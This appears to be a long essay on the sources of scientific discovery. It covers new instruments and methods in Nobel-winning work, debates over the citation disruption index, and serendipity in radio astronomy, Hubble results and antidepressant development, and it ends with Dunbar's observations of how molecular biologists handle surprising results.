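Krauss found that every Nobel-winning discovery used a "sophisticated" method or instrument, and concluded that such tools are the one feature all modern discoveries share. This result is almost inevitable because Krauss defines tools broadly enough to include both particle accelerators and the mathematics behind the Nash equilibrium. Statistical methods alone appear in 62% of all the discoveries on the list.

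Krauss's defence is that tools like particle accelerators and X-ray diffraction are largely unique to science, while people also observe, guess and experiment in business and everyday life. This is a reasonable argument about how to define science, but it does not show that the tools caused the discoveries. Modern laboratories all need electricity too, and that does not show that electricity caused their discoveries.

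*Discovery tools* uses a stricter test, counting a discovery as relying on a new method or tool only if the tool was recently developed and the researchers were the first to apply it to the problem. This is close to the definition of instrument-led discovery, and for some discoveries the claim that the tool made them possible is very strong. Before 2015, no detector was sensitive enough to register gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, so no analysis of older data could have found them. Researchers then upgraded LIGO, a pair of detectors thousands of kilometres apart in the United States, until it could sense a change in distance of one ten-thousandth of the width of a proton, and they found the waves the same year. But Einstein's theory had predicted the waves, and LIGO was built to look for them, so this was both an instrument-led discovery and a hypothesis test, like the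 discovery of the Higgs boson.

In other cases the tool was available long before anyone used it for the discovery. Krauss complains of "large time lags between new methods and discoveries", and notes that economists took up randomised trials decades after medical researchers introduced them in 1948. Such delays weaken the claim that discoveries follow soon after new tools, but they strengthen Krauss's case for spreading tools between fields more quickly.

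The 149 tools and methods make up 28% of the Nobel-winning discoveries, but this share is hard to interpret without knowing how common such work is in general. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, trained a program to recognise papers that mainly contribute a new method and applied it to more than 3 million articles. The share of such papers rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019, and it rose fastest around 1990, when computers were becoming cheap. The program's results matched known classifications more than 93% of the time, though it may misclassify theoretical papers that introduce a statistical model as methods papers.

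New methods are therefore about as common among Nobel Prizes as among ordinary papers, although the periods and definitions differ. Methods papers also made up 30% to 50% of papers at every level of citation, from the top 1% to the bottom 1%. Krauss and colleagues take this as a sign that methods matter throughout science. It also means that a typical methods paper is not much more likely than other papers to become highly cited, even though a few, such as the one introducing the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) for copying DNA, are among the most cited of all.

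Krauss identified the ten methods and tools that researchers have used most often to make Nobel-winning discoveries, and estimated how much the first version of each cost to develop. Each of the ten led to at least four later Nobel-winning discoveries.

| Method or tool | Year | Developed by | Estimated cost in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray diffraction | 1912 | Max von Laue | Under $1,000 |
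| Centrifuge | 1924 | Theodor Svedberg | $1,000–$10,000 |
| Modern statistics | 1925 | Ronald Fisher | Under $1,000 |
| Particle accelerator | 1929 | Ernest Lawrence | $467 |
| Electrophoresis | 1930 | Arne Tiselius | Under $1,000 |
| Electron microscope | 1933 | Ernst Ruska | About $2,800 |
| Partition chromatography | 1941 | Archer Martin and Richard Synge | Under $1,000 |
| NMR spectrometer | 1946 | Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell | $7,379 |
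| Maser, forerunner of the laser | 1954 | Charles Townes | $5,944 |
| PCR | 1985 | Kary Mullis | Under $1,000 |

Six of the ten prototypes cost less than $1,000. The estimates cover only the first working version, and mostly count parts and supplies, such as the filter paper and solvent that Martin and Synge used. Lawrence's larger accelerators soon cost about $47,000 in today's money, and Svedberg obtained about $124,000 in today's money to continue the work on centrifuges. Cheap prototypes are good evidence that a few people with little money can invent an important instrument, but exploring with later versions of it may cost billions.

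Most of the ten inventors were trying to solve a specific problem. Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge to study particles that he couldn't observe with the ultramicroscope. His student Tiselius then developed electrophoresis because the ultracentrifuge did not separate proteins well enough. Townes is the exception, as he built the maser with no particular use in mind. Krauss concludes that technical obstacles inspire the best tools more often than theories do. Because all ten inventors succeeded, we can't tell how many equally practical inventors failed.

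### Does exploration show up in citations?

Nobody could read and classify millions of papers by hand, so some researchers look for breakthroughs in citation patterns. The disruption index measures whether later papers cite a work instead of the earlier work it built on. Its usual formula is:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. A score of 1 means that all of these papers cite the work without its references, and a score of −1 means that they all cite both.

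*What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?* (Leahey, Lee and Funk, 2023) used the Citation Classics essays to classify each paper's main novelty as a method, a theory or a result, and this index to measure how disruptive the paper was. New methods tended to be more disruptive and new theories less disruptive, while new results had no robust effect.

This fits Krauss's emphasis on tools, but citation habits could also explain it. A biologist who uses PCR may cite the paper that introduced it, but has no reason to cite the earlier work its inventors drew on. That raises a methods paper's score whether or not the method replaced anything. Exploratory research mostly produces new results, and for those the study found no clear pattern in either direction.

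The scores of individual papers also show that disruption differs from exploration. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) give Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA a disruption score of 0.96, in the top 1%, and a paper from the Human Genome Project a score of −0.017, in the bottom 6%. Yet the genome project was exploratory, while Watson and Crick were testing a proposed structure.

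Lin and colleagues argue that a high score mainly means that a paper has displaced its own most-cited reference, as Watson and Crick's paper displaced a rival model of DNA by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. A discovery in an unexplored area may have no older answer to displace. Even Nobel-winning papers score only 0.1 on average.

The score also depends heavily on which earlier papers a work cites. If 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only its references, the score is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4. If the work had also cited one famous paper that 900 other papers cite, the score would have been 40 / 1,000, or 0.04, for the same discovery.

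Tests of the index against human judgement have given mixed results. Lin and colleagues, one of whom helped to introduce the index to the study of science, asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and consolidating papers, and the scores agreed well with their choices. But when Leibel and colleagues compared scores with researchers' ratings of their own papers, the papers rated groundbreaking did not score higher. Leibel and colleagues add that either the index or the self-assessments could be at fault.

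In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) examined countries' disruption index scores using data from another study. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers, compared with 26.9% for China. They suggest that the index may reflect the habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or a preference for local references over international ones.

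The best-known result from the index is that science has become less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. Park, Leahey and Funk reported it in Nature in 2023, using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), by Holst, Algaba and colleagues, argues that much of the decline came from faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the critics counted about 970,000 papers with that score in the original data. They checked a random sample of 100 and found that 93 had references the database had missed. Such errors were more common for older papers, which made the past look more disruptive than it was.

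Nature published the criticism on 12 August 2026 under a milder title, which said the errors "can partially drive" the decline. But the critics' university, VUB in Brussels, announced that almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected. Park, Leahey and Funk had already rejected that claim in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), and Nature published their reply on the same day as the criticism. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that the decline remains large even with the critics' own data and statistical model, and that a fifth of the works in those data were items such as editorials, obituaries and book reviews, which often have no references to record.

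Faulty records are only one objection. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that scores should be expected to fall anyway, because there are more papers to cite and reference lists have grown. On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies. Most found a decline, including some that did not use citations. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote that paper. The studies that did not use citations covered subjects such as car models and Japanese woodblock prints, so they avoid the problem of missing references but provide little evidence about science.

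Part of the disagreement may matter less than it appears from the headlines. One study found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about the same.

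## Records from two fields, astronomy and drug discovery

Astronomers and drug researchers have gone through lists of discoveries in their own fields and asked how each came about. Their lists are far shorter than Krauss's list of 761, but the compilers often knew the history behind the published papers, and some had taken part in it. Radio astronomers conclude that nearly two-thirds of their field's key discoveries did not come directly from theory, whereas pharmacologists who studied 20 modern antidepressants found that luck had helped with only two.

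### Harwit's list of cosmic phenomena

The astrophysicist Martin Harwit examined 43 "cosmic phenomena" in his book *Cosmic Discovery* (1981), which he summarised the same year in *Physicists and astronomy*. The list starts with stars, planets and novae, known since antiquity, and runs to the 1970s, when astronomers reported gamma-ray bursts. He chose phenomena prominent in textbooks and reference works, and where possible dated each by the first clear published report.

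New phenomena tended to follow soon after new technology. Researchers discovered 14 of the 43 phenomena between 1954 and 1979. Most of these 14 discoveries required a powerful new technique and came within five years of its introduction to astronomy, and none used an instrument more than 25 years old.

One of Harwit's older examples is William Huggins, an Englishman with a private observatory. In 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen announced that they could identify a chemical element from the pattern of lines in its light. Huggins wanted to extend the method to the rest of the sky, so he and a neighbour, the chemist William Allen Miller, built a spectroscope for his telescope. In August 1864 he pointed it at a nebula in the constellation Draco. Astronomers had long suspected that nebulae were made up of many stars, whose light would have spread into a continuous band of colour. Huggins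 saw only a short line and at first thought the instrument was out of order, but the line came from a cloud of glowing gas.

Short delays like this are good evidence that the instrument made the discovery possible, especially where nothing older could have worked. X-rays from space do not get through the atmosphere, so nobody could discover an X-ray star before sending a detector above it. But *The Astronomical Zoo*, a set of University of Sheffield lecture notes, suggests that delays may also have become shorter because more astronomers were trying each new technique. Harwit's list, like other lists of successes, leaves out the new instruments that found nothing new.

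Harwit accepted that "cosmic phenomenon" has no unique definition, but expected most astronomers to draw up a similar list. The Sheffield lecturer would have left out several of his entries, added others and changed some of the dates.

Many of the discoverers came from outside astronomy. According to Harwit, physicists made two-thirds of the major post-war discoveries in observational astronomy, although they were less than a third of the workforce. Much of their equipment came from the military. The American Vela satellites, for example, were monitoring for secret nuclear tests when they detected gamma-ray bursts.

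In his article, Harwit writes that none of the many observers he had named clearly anticipated what they found, but he does not count how many of the 43 phenomena were unpredicted. In *The Growth of Astrophysical Understanding* (2003), he adds that most of the new classes of object that astronomers found with sharper instruments "came as huge surprises".

However, a list of new phenomena is bound to contain many surprises. Harwit puts theoretical discoveries, such as black holes, and analytical work in separate categories. In analytical work, which he describes as astronomers' day-to-day activity, they try to understand things they have already found. An astronomer who tests a model of how a supernova evolves, for example, could do excellent work without adding anything to the list. Harwit's record is therefore good evidence about how people find new kinds of object in the sky, but not about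 how much of astronomy is exploratory.

### Looking where nobody has looked

Harwit plotted wavelength against angular resolution, the finest detail an instrument can make out, to show why new instruments led to new phenomena. He shaded the areas that astronomers could observe in 1939, 1959 and 1979. Most of the phenomena discovered in the 1960s and 1970s lie outside the area shaded for 1959. To discover quasars, which are compact and extremely bright, astronomers needed radio instruments that could distinguish details smaller than a few seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). They needed a resolution about a thousand times finer to discover superluminal sources, which appear to expand faster than light.

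Instruments also differ in dimensions other than resolution and wavelength, such as sensitivity. In 1939, astronomers' instruments had enough resolution to find infrared stars, but their detectors were not sensitive enough until well after the Second World War.

Astronomers give different rules of thumb for how large an improvement has to be. Fabian (2009), in *Serendipity in Astronomy*, suggests looking at least three times "deeper" than before. Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues, in *The Exploration of the Unknown* (2004), recommend at least a tenfold improvement in sensitivity, resolution, coverage or some other capability. Norris makes the simplest assumption, that the chance of an unexpected discovery is proportional to the volume of new parameter space a telescope explores, but concedes that this volume is hard to measure.

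Harwit also estimated how many major phenomena remain to be discovered by checking how often astronomers had found the same phenomenon in two quite different ways. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If few of the second catch have marks, the lake must contain many fish.

Suppose that one kind of instrument reveals n₁ phenomena, another kind reveals n₂, and m phenomena appear in both groups. If the two searches are independent and every phenomenon is equally easy to find, a simple estimate of the total is:

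N = n₁ × n₂ / m

With 20 phenomena in the first group, 15 in the second and 3 in both, the estimated total is 100, of which astronomers would know 32. The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. If only 2 phenomena were in both groups, the total would be 150 and astronomers would know 22% of them. If 4 were in both, the total would be 75 and they would know 41%.

Harwit applied Poisson statistics, which describe how often independent events happen when we know their average rate. In a simple version, astronomers come across each phenomenon in λ independent ways on average. The chance that they never come across it is e^(−λ), and the ratio of phenomena found in exactly two ways to those found in exactly one is λ/2. If they had found 40 phenomena in one way and 8 in two, λ would be 0.4, and about 67% of all phenomena would still be unknown.

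Harwit estimated that astronomers had seen perhaps 30% or 40% of the major phenomena they will ever discover from light and other radiation, cosmic rays, neutrinos and material captured from space. His list has 43 phenomena, so the total would be between about 108 and 143.

The true number could well be higher. Some phenomena are bright or common enough to turn up in almost any search, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Fabian objects that Harwit gave every phenomenon equal weight, and expects discoveries to continue long after Harwit thought they would slow down. Harwit did not include gravitational waves among his sources of information, so anything that only they can reveal would add to the total. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the percentage is accurate, but agree that plenty of surprises remain.

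*The SKA and the Unknown Unknowns* (Wilkinson, 2015) reports that the rate of discovery in radio astronomy had fallen over the previous ten years, although digital technology had improved rapidly. CSIRO (2016), Australia's national science agency, published a list of the top 25 radio discoveries, and only two date from after 1980: planets outside the solar system in 1991 and fast radio bursts in 2007. Radio astronomers may be running out of major phenomena to find. But Wilkinson also points out that one large telescope was being built and another upgraded during the slow decade, and that people may need years to recognise which recent findings matter.

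### Where "seven planned discoveries" comes from

Norris writes that at least half of the major discoveries in astronomy were unexpected, and gives a count by the radio astronomer Ron Ekers as an example. According to Norris, Ekers examined 17 major discoveries from the last 60 years and found that only seven came from systematic observations designed to test a hypothesis or investigate a type of object. An earlier paper, *The SKA Mid-frequency All-sky Continuum Survey* by Norris, Basu and colleagues (2014), gives seven out of 18.

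The text of Ekers's original paper, *Big and Small* (2010), gives neither total. Ekers plotted a 2004 list by Wilkinson and colleagues of 17 discoveries dating from 1933 to 1997, all from radio astronomy at metre and centimetre wavelengths. The figure Norris quotes for astronomy therefore covers only one branch of it, and four of the discoveries were made before 1950.

| Role of theory, according to Wilkinson and colleagues | Discoveries |
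|---|---|
| None given (9) | Cosmic radio emission; its non-thermal part; solar radio bursts; radio sources outside our galaxy; the rotation of Mercury and Venus; quasars; cosmic masers; pulsars; the first planets outside the solar system |
| Somebody had predicted it, but the prediction played no part (2) | Cosmic microwave background; superluminal motion |
| Theory helped to motivate or guide the search (6) | The 21 cm line of hydrogen; tests of general relativity; interstellar molecules; binary neutron stars and gravitational radiation; gravitational lenses; the size of a gamma-ray burst's fireball |

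Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that 11 of the 17 discoveries, or 65%, were not a direct result of theory. Norris counts ten as unexpected, so the two classifications differ on at least one discovery. Of the 13 discoveries made since 1950, seven, or 54%, were not a direct result of theory. All four earlier discoveries are in the "none given" group, which fits Ekers's observation that serendipity is more common when a new branch of science begins.

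Some of the classifications are debatable. Wilkinson and colleagues give theory a role in the discovery of gravitational lenses, massive objects that bend the light of something behind them. Einstein's theory had predicted the bending, but Fabian recounts that the astronomers who found the first double image of a quasar in 1979 were making routine measurements of a large sample. The two images looked so alike that the astronomers first suspected the operator had not moved the telescope. Reclassifying this discovery would raise the share from 65% to 71%.

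A bigger problem is that Wilkinson and colleagues selected the discoveries to illustrate what astronomers find in new parts of parameter space. They were arguing for a design of the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a huge radio telescope, that would leave room for surprises. Even if the 17 discoveries were a random sample, a share of 65% would be compatible with a true share of about 41% to 83%.

Norris cites six studies for the claim that at least half of major discoveries were unexpected, but they are not independent. One is Harwit's book, and the other five are by Wilkinson, Kellermann, Ekers and their co-authors, who partly reused the same list. In *The exploration of the unknown* (2009), Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues go further than the 2004 paper and say that the great radio discoveries did not result from trying to test any particular theoretical model. Yet the discoveries they name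 include precise tests of whether gravity bends radio waves as Einstein predicted. In *The 59th Karl Jansky Lecture* (2025), Kellermann more cautiously calls the outstanding discoveries "mostly serendipitous".

The same group provides a smaller record that is harder to dismiss, because the researchers didn't choose the cases. Radio astronomers set out to measure the temperatures of the other planets, which they could predict from each planet's distance from the Sun and the share of sunlight it reflects. Kellermann and colleagues report that every planet except Mars surprised them. Venus was close to 600°C, and Saturn, Uranus and Neptune were all warmer than sunlight could explain. Jupiter's radio signal was too strong to be heat and turned out to come from radiation belts. Astronomers thought the same side of Mercury always faced the Sun, so they expected its night side to be extremely cold,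 but it was near room temperature. Radar measurements then showed that Mercury rotates every 59 days instead of every 88.

Simple measurements with a new kind of instrument produced surprises for six of the seven planets. However, seven neighbouring planets are a small sample, and the astronomers who reported the surprises were keen to make the case for exploration.

### What the Hubble Space Telescope was supposed to find

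Norris also compares the Hubble Space Telescope's achievements with the plans for it. The achievements are the top ten that National Geographic magazine chose in 2005. The plans come from the telescope's funding proposal and from projects that individual scientists had prepared in advance.

| How the work began | Discoveries in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Key project in the funding proposal (1) | A better value for how fast the universe expands |
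| Planned by individual scientists (4) | Galaxies around quasars; masses of giant black holes; atmospheres of planets outside the solar system; planetary nebulae |
| Unplanned (5) | Dark energy; Comet Shoemaker–Levy; the deep fields; discs around young stars in Orion; galaxies that host gamma-ray bursts |

The funding proposal's two other key projects produced no top-ten discoveries. The unplanned half of the list includes two of the three most cited discoveries and the only one to win a Nobel Prize, dark energy.

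These figures are strong evidence that a funding proposal is a poor guide to what a telescope will be famous for, but weaker evidence that discoveries are unexpected. Norris later warns that a survey could miss "the 90% of discoveries that are unexpected", but only 50% of the discoveries in the table were unplanned. The share reaches 90% only if we also count as unexpected the four discoveries that individual scientists had planned.

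Even the five unplanned discoveries were not all exploratory. Astronomers discovered dark energy, the name for whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe, while measuring distant exploding stars to find out how much gravity was slowing the expansion. They had a theory, a quantity to measure and a clear expectation, which turned out to be wrong. Comet Shoemaker–Levy hit Jupiter four years after Hubble's launch, so nobody could have put it in a proposal, but astronomers knew about the collision in advance and prepared for it. The deep fields, long exposures of small patches of sky, are a much better example of exploration. Norris says astronomers made them mainly to explore the early universe and not to test specific models.

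Other telescopes also proved useful beyond their original purposes. The Very Large Array in New Mexico spent only about a quarter of its first decade's observing time on the topics that had justified its funding, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Kellermann and colleagues relate that William Gordon designed the 1,000-foot dish at Arecibo in Puerto Rico to study the upper atmosphere with radar, but miscalculated the size he needed. A much smaller and cheaper dish would have been enough. By the time this became clear, people were enthusiastic about the big dish, and Gordon got the money from the military. Astronomers later used it to find the first planets outside the solar system and the first evidence of gravitational radiation.

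### How Jocelyn Bell noticed pulsars

The discovery of pulsars began with an unexpected flicker that Margaret Clark, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed in some radio sources in 1962 and 1963 while measuring their positions. Her receiver responded more quickly than most, so it picked up changes over one or two seconds that other telescopes might have smoothed out. Gas streaming out from the Sun was making compact sources twinkle, much as air makes stars twinkle, but senior colleagues thought her equipment was faulty.

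Antony Hewish then designed a telescope to study this flickering, with a large collecting area and an even faster response. Jocelyn Bell, another graduate student, helped build it and was to write her thesis on the results. While going through miles of paper charts by hand, she noticed a bit of "scruff" that did not look like flickering or interference from the ground.

The scruff came back every 23 hours and 56 minutes. The stars take that long to return to the same place in the sky, whereas most human activity follows a 24-hour day. When Bell looked more closely, she found a pulse every 1.3 seconds. A receiver that averaged its signal over ten seconds would have merged seven or eight pulses into one faint, steady source. Hewish and Bell considered whether the signal could come from another civilisation, but ruled this out when they found more sources like it. Astronomers soon concluded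 that pulsars were rapidly spinning neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of exploded stars.

Norris lists what Bell needed:

- a telescope that explored a new part of parameter space, in this case rapid changes over a large area of sky
- enough knowledge of the instrument to tell a signal from interference
- the chance to look at all the data by eye
- the ability to recognise something unexpected
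- an open mind
- a supportive environment
- persistence.

*Accelerating the Rate of Astronomical Discovery* reports that Bell also attributed her discovery to knowledge of the instrument and a research group that encouraged creativity and risk-taking. Kellermann and colleagues describe a less supportive environment, in which Bell kept going even though her supervisor was pressing her to concentrate on her thesis.

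Finding pulsars took more than the new telescope, and other instruments could also have found them. Charles Schisler, an American Air Force officer at a missile warning station in Alaska, independently noticed ten pulsars. He understood celestial navigation, so he realised that a signal returning every 23 hours and 56 minutes came from a source among the stars, but his work stayed secret for decades. Fabian adds that X-ray data recorded shortly before the Cambridge discovery contained pulses from the Crab Nebula, but the researchers missed them at the time because of how they analysed the data.

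Theory could have helped Bell and Hewish, but they did not know the 1930s paper in which Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky proposed neutron stars. Most astronomers would also have had good reason not to look for neutron stars, since an object smaller than London seemed far too small to see from another star. Fabian remarks that a journal would rightly have rejected any paper predicting that astronomers would detect one.

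Bell's method would be impossible on many newer telescopes. Norris expected ASKAP, an Australian radio telescope, to generate about 70 petabytes of data a year, which computers would reduce to about 4 petabytes of images before discarding most of the rest. No astronomer could look through that much data, so Norris wants software to search it for anomalies. Signals detectable only as rapid changes could be lost when the computers make the images, unless another program checks the data first.

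### Discoveries that astronomers predicted

Astronomers have also made major discoveries by looking for what theory predicted, as LIGO's builders did with gravitational waves. Hendrik van de Hulst predicted in 1944 that hydrogen would give off radio waves with a wavelength of 21 cm, and Harold Ewen and Edward Purcell detected them in 1951.

How a discovery is classified sometimes depends on who makes it first. In 1965, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, while trying to understand excess noise in an antenna at Bell Laboratories. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton was then building an instrument to look for this radiation, which Dicke had predicted. If his group had been a little quicker, the discovery would have counted as a successful test of a prediction.

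Astronomers had also deliberately looked for planets around ordinary stars, but the first one they found, in 1995, surprised them. They had expected other solar systems to resemble ours, where Jupiter takes 12 years to orbit the Sun. The new planet had about the mass of Jupiter but orbited its star in four days. This made it much easier to detect, because it moved its star at about 60 metres per second, while Jupiter moves the Sun at 12.5.

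Wrong theories have also delayed discoveries. In 1968 the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in the United States turned down a proposal to search for water molecules in space with its 140-foot telescope, because theoretical arguments suggested the signal would be too weak. Another team then found a very strong signal with a dish about 20 feet across.

The CSIRO list has categories for most of these situations. It includes discoveries predicted from theory, discoveries in which a prediction played no role, discoveries delayed by an incorrect theory, discoveries made while looking for something else, and discoveries made while "just looking". Only "just looking" clearly matches exploratory research. Pulsars belong under looking for something else, and so would an unexpected result from a strict hypothesis test. A count that combines these last two categories as "unexpected" will overstate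 how much astronomers explored on purpose.

### Planned and accidental drugs

Drug researchers usually start with a disease to treat, so they know what kind of result they want, but they may not know how a successful drug would work. In phenotypic screening, they give many compounds to cells or animals and keep those that have the desired effect. In target-based discovery, they choose a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that they believe plays a part in the disease, then look for a compound that acts on it. The choice of target is a hypothesis about the disease. A phenotypic screen needs no such hypothesis, but it isn't completely open-ended, because researchers decide in advance which effect to look for.

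The two best-known counts of first-in-class drugs, which are the first to work by a particular mechanism, had opposite results. Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, concluded that phenotypic screening had produced more of the small-molecule drugs than target-based discovery had. Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann (2014), in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*, concluded that most first-in-class drugs had come from target-based discovery.

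The disagreement is partly about definitions. Eder and colleagues included biologics, such as antibodies, which researchers nearly always design for a chosen target. They put drugs that chemists had developed from a compound with known effects in a separate group, and used the term "phenotypic screening" only for screens that began without such a compound. Their count also covered a longer period, so it included more drugs from programmes that began after molecular biology made targets easier to identify.

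Definitions alone can make a large difference, as an invented example shows. Of 60 new drugs, 20 are biologics that all began with a target. The other 40 are small molecules, of which 16 began with a target, 14 with a compound known to have a useful effect, and 10 with an open phenotypic screen. Someone who counts only small molecules and combines the last two categories will find that 60% came from observing effects, while someone who counts all 60 drugs and keeps the categories separate will find that 60% came from targets and 17% from phenotypic screening.

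A newer analysis addresses luck instead. López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues (2025), in *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, went back to the original publications on 20 modern antidepressants and sorted them into four patterns:

| Pattern | Number of drugs |
|---|---|
| Purely serendipitous | 0 |
| A chance finding that led to planned development | 1 (moclobemide) |
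| A planned discovery that led to a chance finding | 1 (esketamine) |
| No serendipity | 18 |

Fluoxetine, better known as Prozac, is one of the 18. In the 1960s researchers found that older antidepressants prevent nerve cells from reabsorbing serotonin, a chemical messenger. This supported the hypothesis that serotonin plays a role in depression. In the early 1970s a team set out to find a compound that did the same without the older drugs' effects on the heart. They made 55 related compounds and in 1972 identified fluoxetine as the most potent and selective. American regulators approved it in 1987.

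Moclobemide came from a programme in Basel to lower blood fats. It failed at that, but tests in rats showed that it blocked the same enzyme as earlier antidepressants, so the researchers developed it for depression. Esketamine is a form of ketamine, an anaesthetic whose effect on depression was discovered in people taking it illegally.

The share of lucky discoveries rises if we count only the first of each kind. López-Muñoz and colleagues divide the drugs into nine families and name a typical example of each. Luck played a part in finding two of the nine examples, moclobemide and esketamine, or 22%, compared with 10% of all the drugs. Many of the other drugs are close relatives of one another. Finding escitalopram and desvenlafaxine, for instance, didn't require luck, because escitalopram is one of the two mirror-image forms that make up citalopram, and desvenlafaxine is what the body turns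 venlafaxine into.

Fluoxetine's developers relied on the older antidepressants of the 1950s, and chance played a much larger part in the discovery of those drugs. In earlier work with the same method, López-Muñoz and colleagues found that serendipity had contributed to most of that decade's psychiatric drugs. They also cite another team's estimate that it had contributed to 24% of all drugs on the market at the time of the estimate. The low figure for modern antidepressants therefore applies to a period when researchers were mostly improving on effects that others had found by chance.

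"No serendipity" does not always mean that the hypothesis was correct or that the developers got the result they wanted. Atomoxetine began as an antidepressant but worked better for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and American regulators approved it for that use in 2002. It is not among the 20 because the list includes only drugs that became antidepressants. On a similar list of drugs for attention disorders, it would count as a surprise.

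### Why the figures differ so much

The astronomers counted a new phenomenon once somebody had reported it, often before anyone could explain it, whereas the pharmacologists counted a drug only after years of development, including clinical trials that test whether it works. Ketamine's effect on depression was noticed by accident, but esketamine became an approved treatment only after researchers had tested that effect deliberately.

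Looking without a hypothesis also takes fewer resources in astronomy. A telescope that surveys the sky records millions of objects at once, whether or not anybody is interested in them, so it makes sense to see what is there. A drug developer who wants to know whether a compound relieves depression must eventually give it to patients for weeks, and can do this with only a few of the possible compounds. As Laura Franklin argued about yeast genes, a hypothesis about where to look is more useful when each measurement takes more resources.

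In both fields, the kind of discovery people make depends on the field's age. Radio astronomers made their least expected discoveries when the whole radio sky was new to them, and psychiatrists found their first effective drugs largely by chance. The modern antidepressants came later, and they resemble the early radio discoveries less than the psychiatric drugs of the 1950s do.

Krauss's figure for serendipity in science as a whole, one in six, falls between the two, as we might expect from a list that mixes phenomena with theories, methods and treatments. The figures also measure different things. Wilkinson and colleagues asked whether theory had led to a discovery, while Krauss asked whether luck had played a part, as did López-Muñoz and colleagues.

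## Observation and experiments on how people and language models explore

Lists of famous discoveries leave out the work that led nowhere, and the papers behind them often omit how the work went. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar avoided both problems by watching scientists at work. *How scientists think* describes the year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, following projects that had just started or were about to start, when nobody knew which would succeed.

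Dunbar found that the best place to record scientists was the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presents new results and the others question them, so people reason aloud. Interviews and notebooks were less reliable, because the scientists often couldn't remember how they had arrived at an idea. Before each meeting, he interviewed the presenter about their hypotheses and what they thought the data meant. He then taped the meeting and interviewed the presenter again afterwards. In one laboratory, he was taping when the group discovered how certain cells spread into particular parts of the body.

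### What scientists do with a surprise

For *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), Dunbar and three colleagues later analysed 12 taped meetings, four from each of three laboratories. They compared 417 results from 165 experiments with the scientists' predictions, and more than half of the results did not match.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
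|---|---|---|
| All results | 417 | |
| Inconsistent with the prediction | 223 | 53% |
| Followed up in further experiments | 154 | 69% |
| Appeared again in the follow-up | 84 | 55% |
| Then explained by theory, not by a fault in the method | 51 | 61% |

The scientists at first blamed 196 of the 223 surprises (88%) on the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and considered a theoretical explanation for only 27. After a surprise recurred, they offered a theoretical explanation 61% of the time. Their caution was reasonable, because they knew how often experiments go wrong, and nearly half of the surprises they followed up did not recur.

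The same researchers found a similar pattern in 32 students, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a red pill made patients happy. Each student saw cases with a plausible mechanism, such as an effect on serotonin, and cases with an implausible one, such as an effect on bacteria unrelated to mood. The students gave strong evidence less weight when the mechanism was implausible, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after 40 patients.

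In an earlier and smaller analysis, Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker also counted exploratory results, for which the scientists had made no prediction. Four meetings of one laboratory covered 70 experimental conditions, of which 22 gave expected results, 18 gave unexpected results and 30 (43%) were exploratory. By comparison, only about 4% of the major discoveries on Krauss's list came from experiments that tested no hypothesis.

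The two figures can both be right. Scientists may add many conditions out of curiosity to a project that tests a hypothesis, and may then present the whole project as a test in the final paper. But the 43% comes from only six experiments, in a laboratory that Dunbar chose for this analysis because it had produced many expected and unexpected findings. The larger analysis has no exploratory category, so it cannot be used to confirm the figure.

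The group paid far more attention to surprises than to expected results. Dunbar counted 176 interactions about the 18 unexpected findings, roughly ten each, and 23 about the 22 expected ones, roughly one each. Ten of the surprises contradicted the scientists' hypothesis, and eight of these led to new hypotheses. The scientists ignored some surprises, mainly early in a project when the result contradicted only a minor assumption made to get the experiment working.

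In the analysis of the smaller sample, Dunbar found that scientists made little attempt to explain surprises away, but in the analysis of the larger one, they usually began by blaming the method. How often scientists seem open to a surprise may therefore depend on the laboratory and on how researchers code the scientists' statements.

### Why so few surprises become lucky discoveries

These scientists found 53% of their results surprising, more than three times the share of major discoveries that Krauss attributes to serendipity (about one in six). Most of the gap arises because a serendipitous discovery has to be valuable, while an unexpected result may be a mistake. Only 51 of the 417 results (12%) were surprises that recurred and led to a theoretical explanation, and few of those would make a list of great discoveries.

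The 28 projects in the larger analysis also produced an average of 15 results each, of which eight were unexpected. If one surprise were enough to make a discovery serendipitous, almost every discovery from these laboratories would qualify. Someone who classifies a famous discovery looks for a lucky moment that shaped the outcome, and the published account often omits the smaller surprises.

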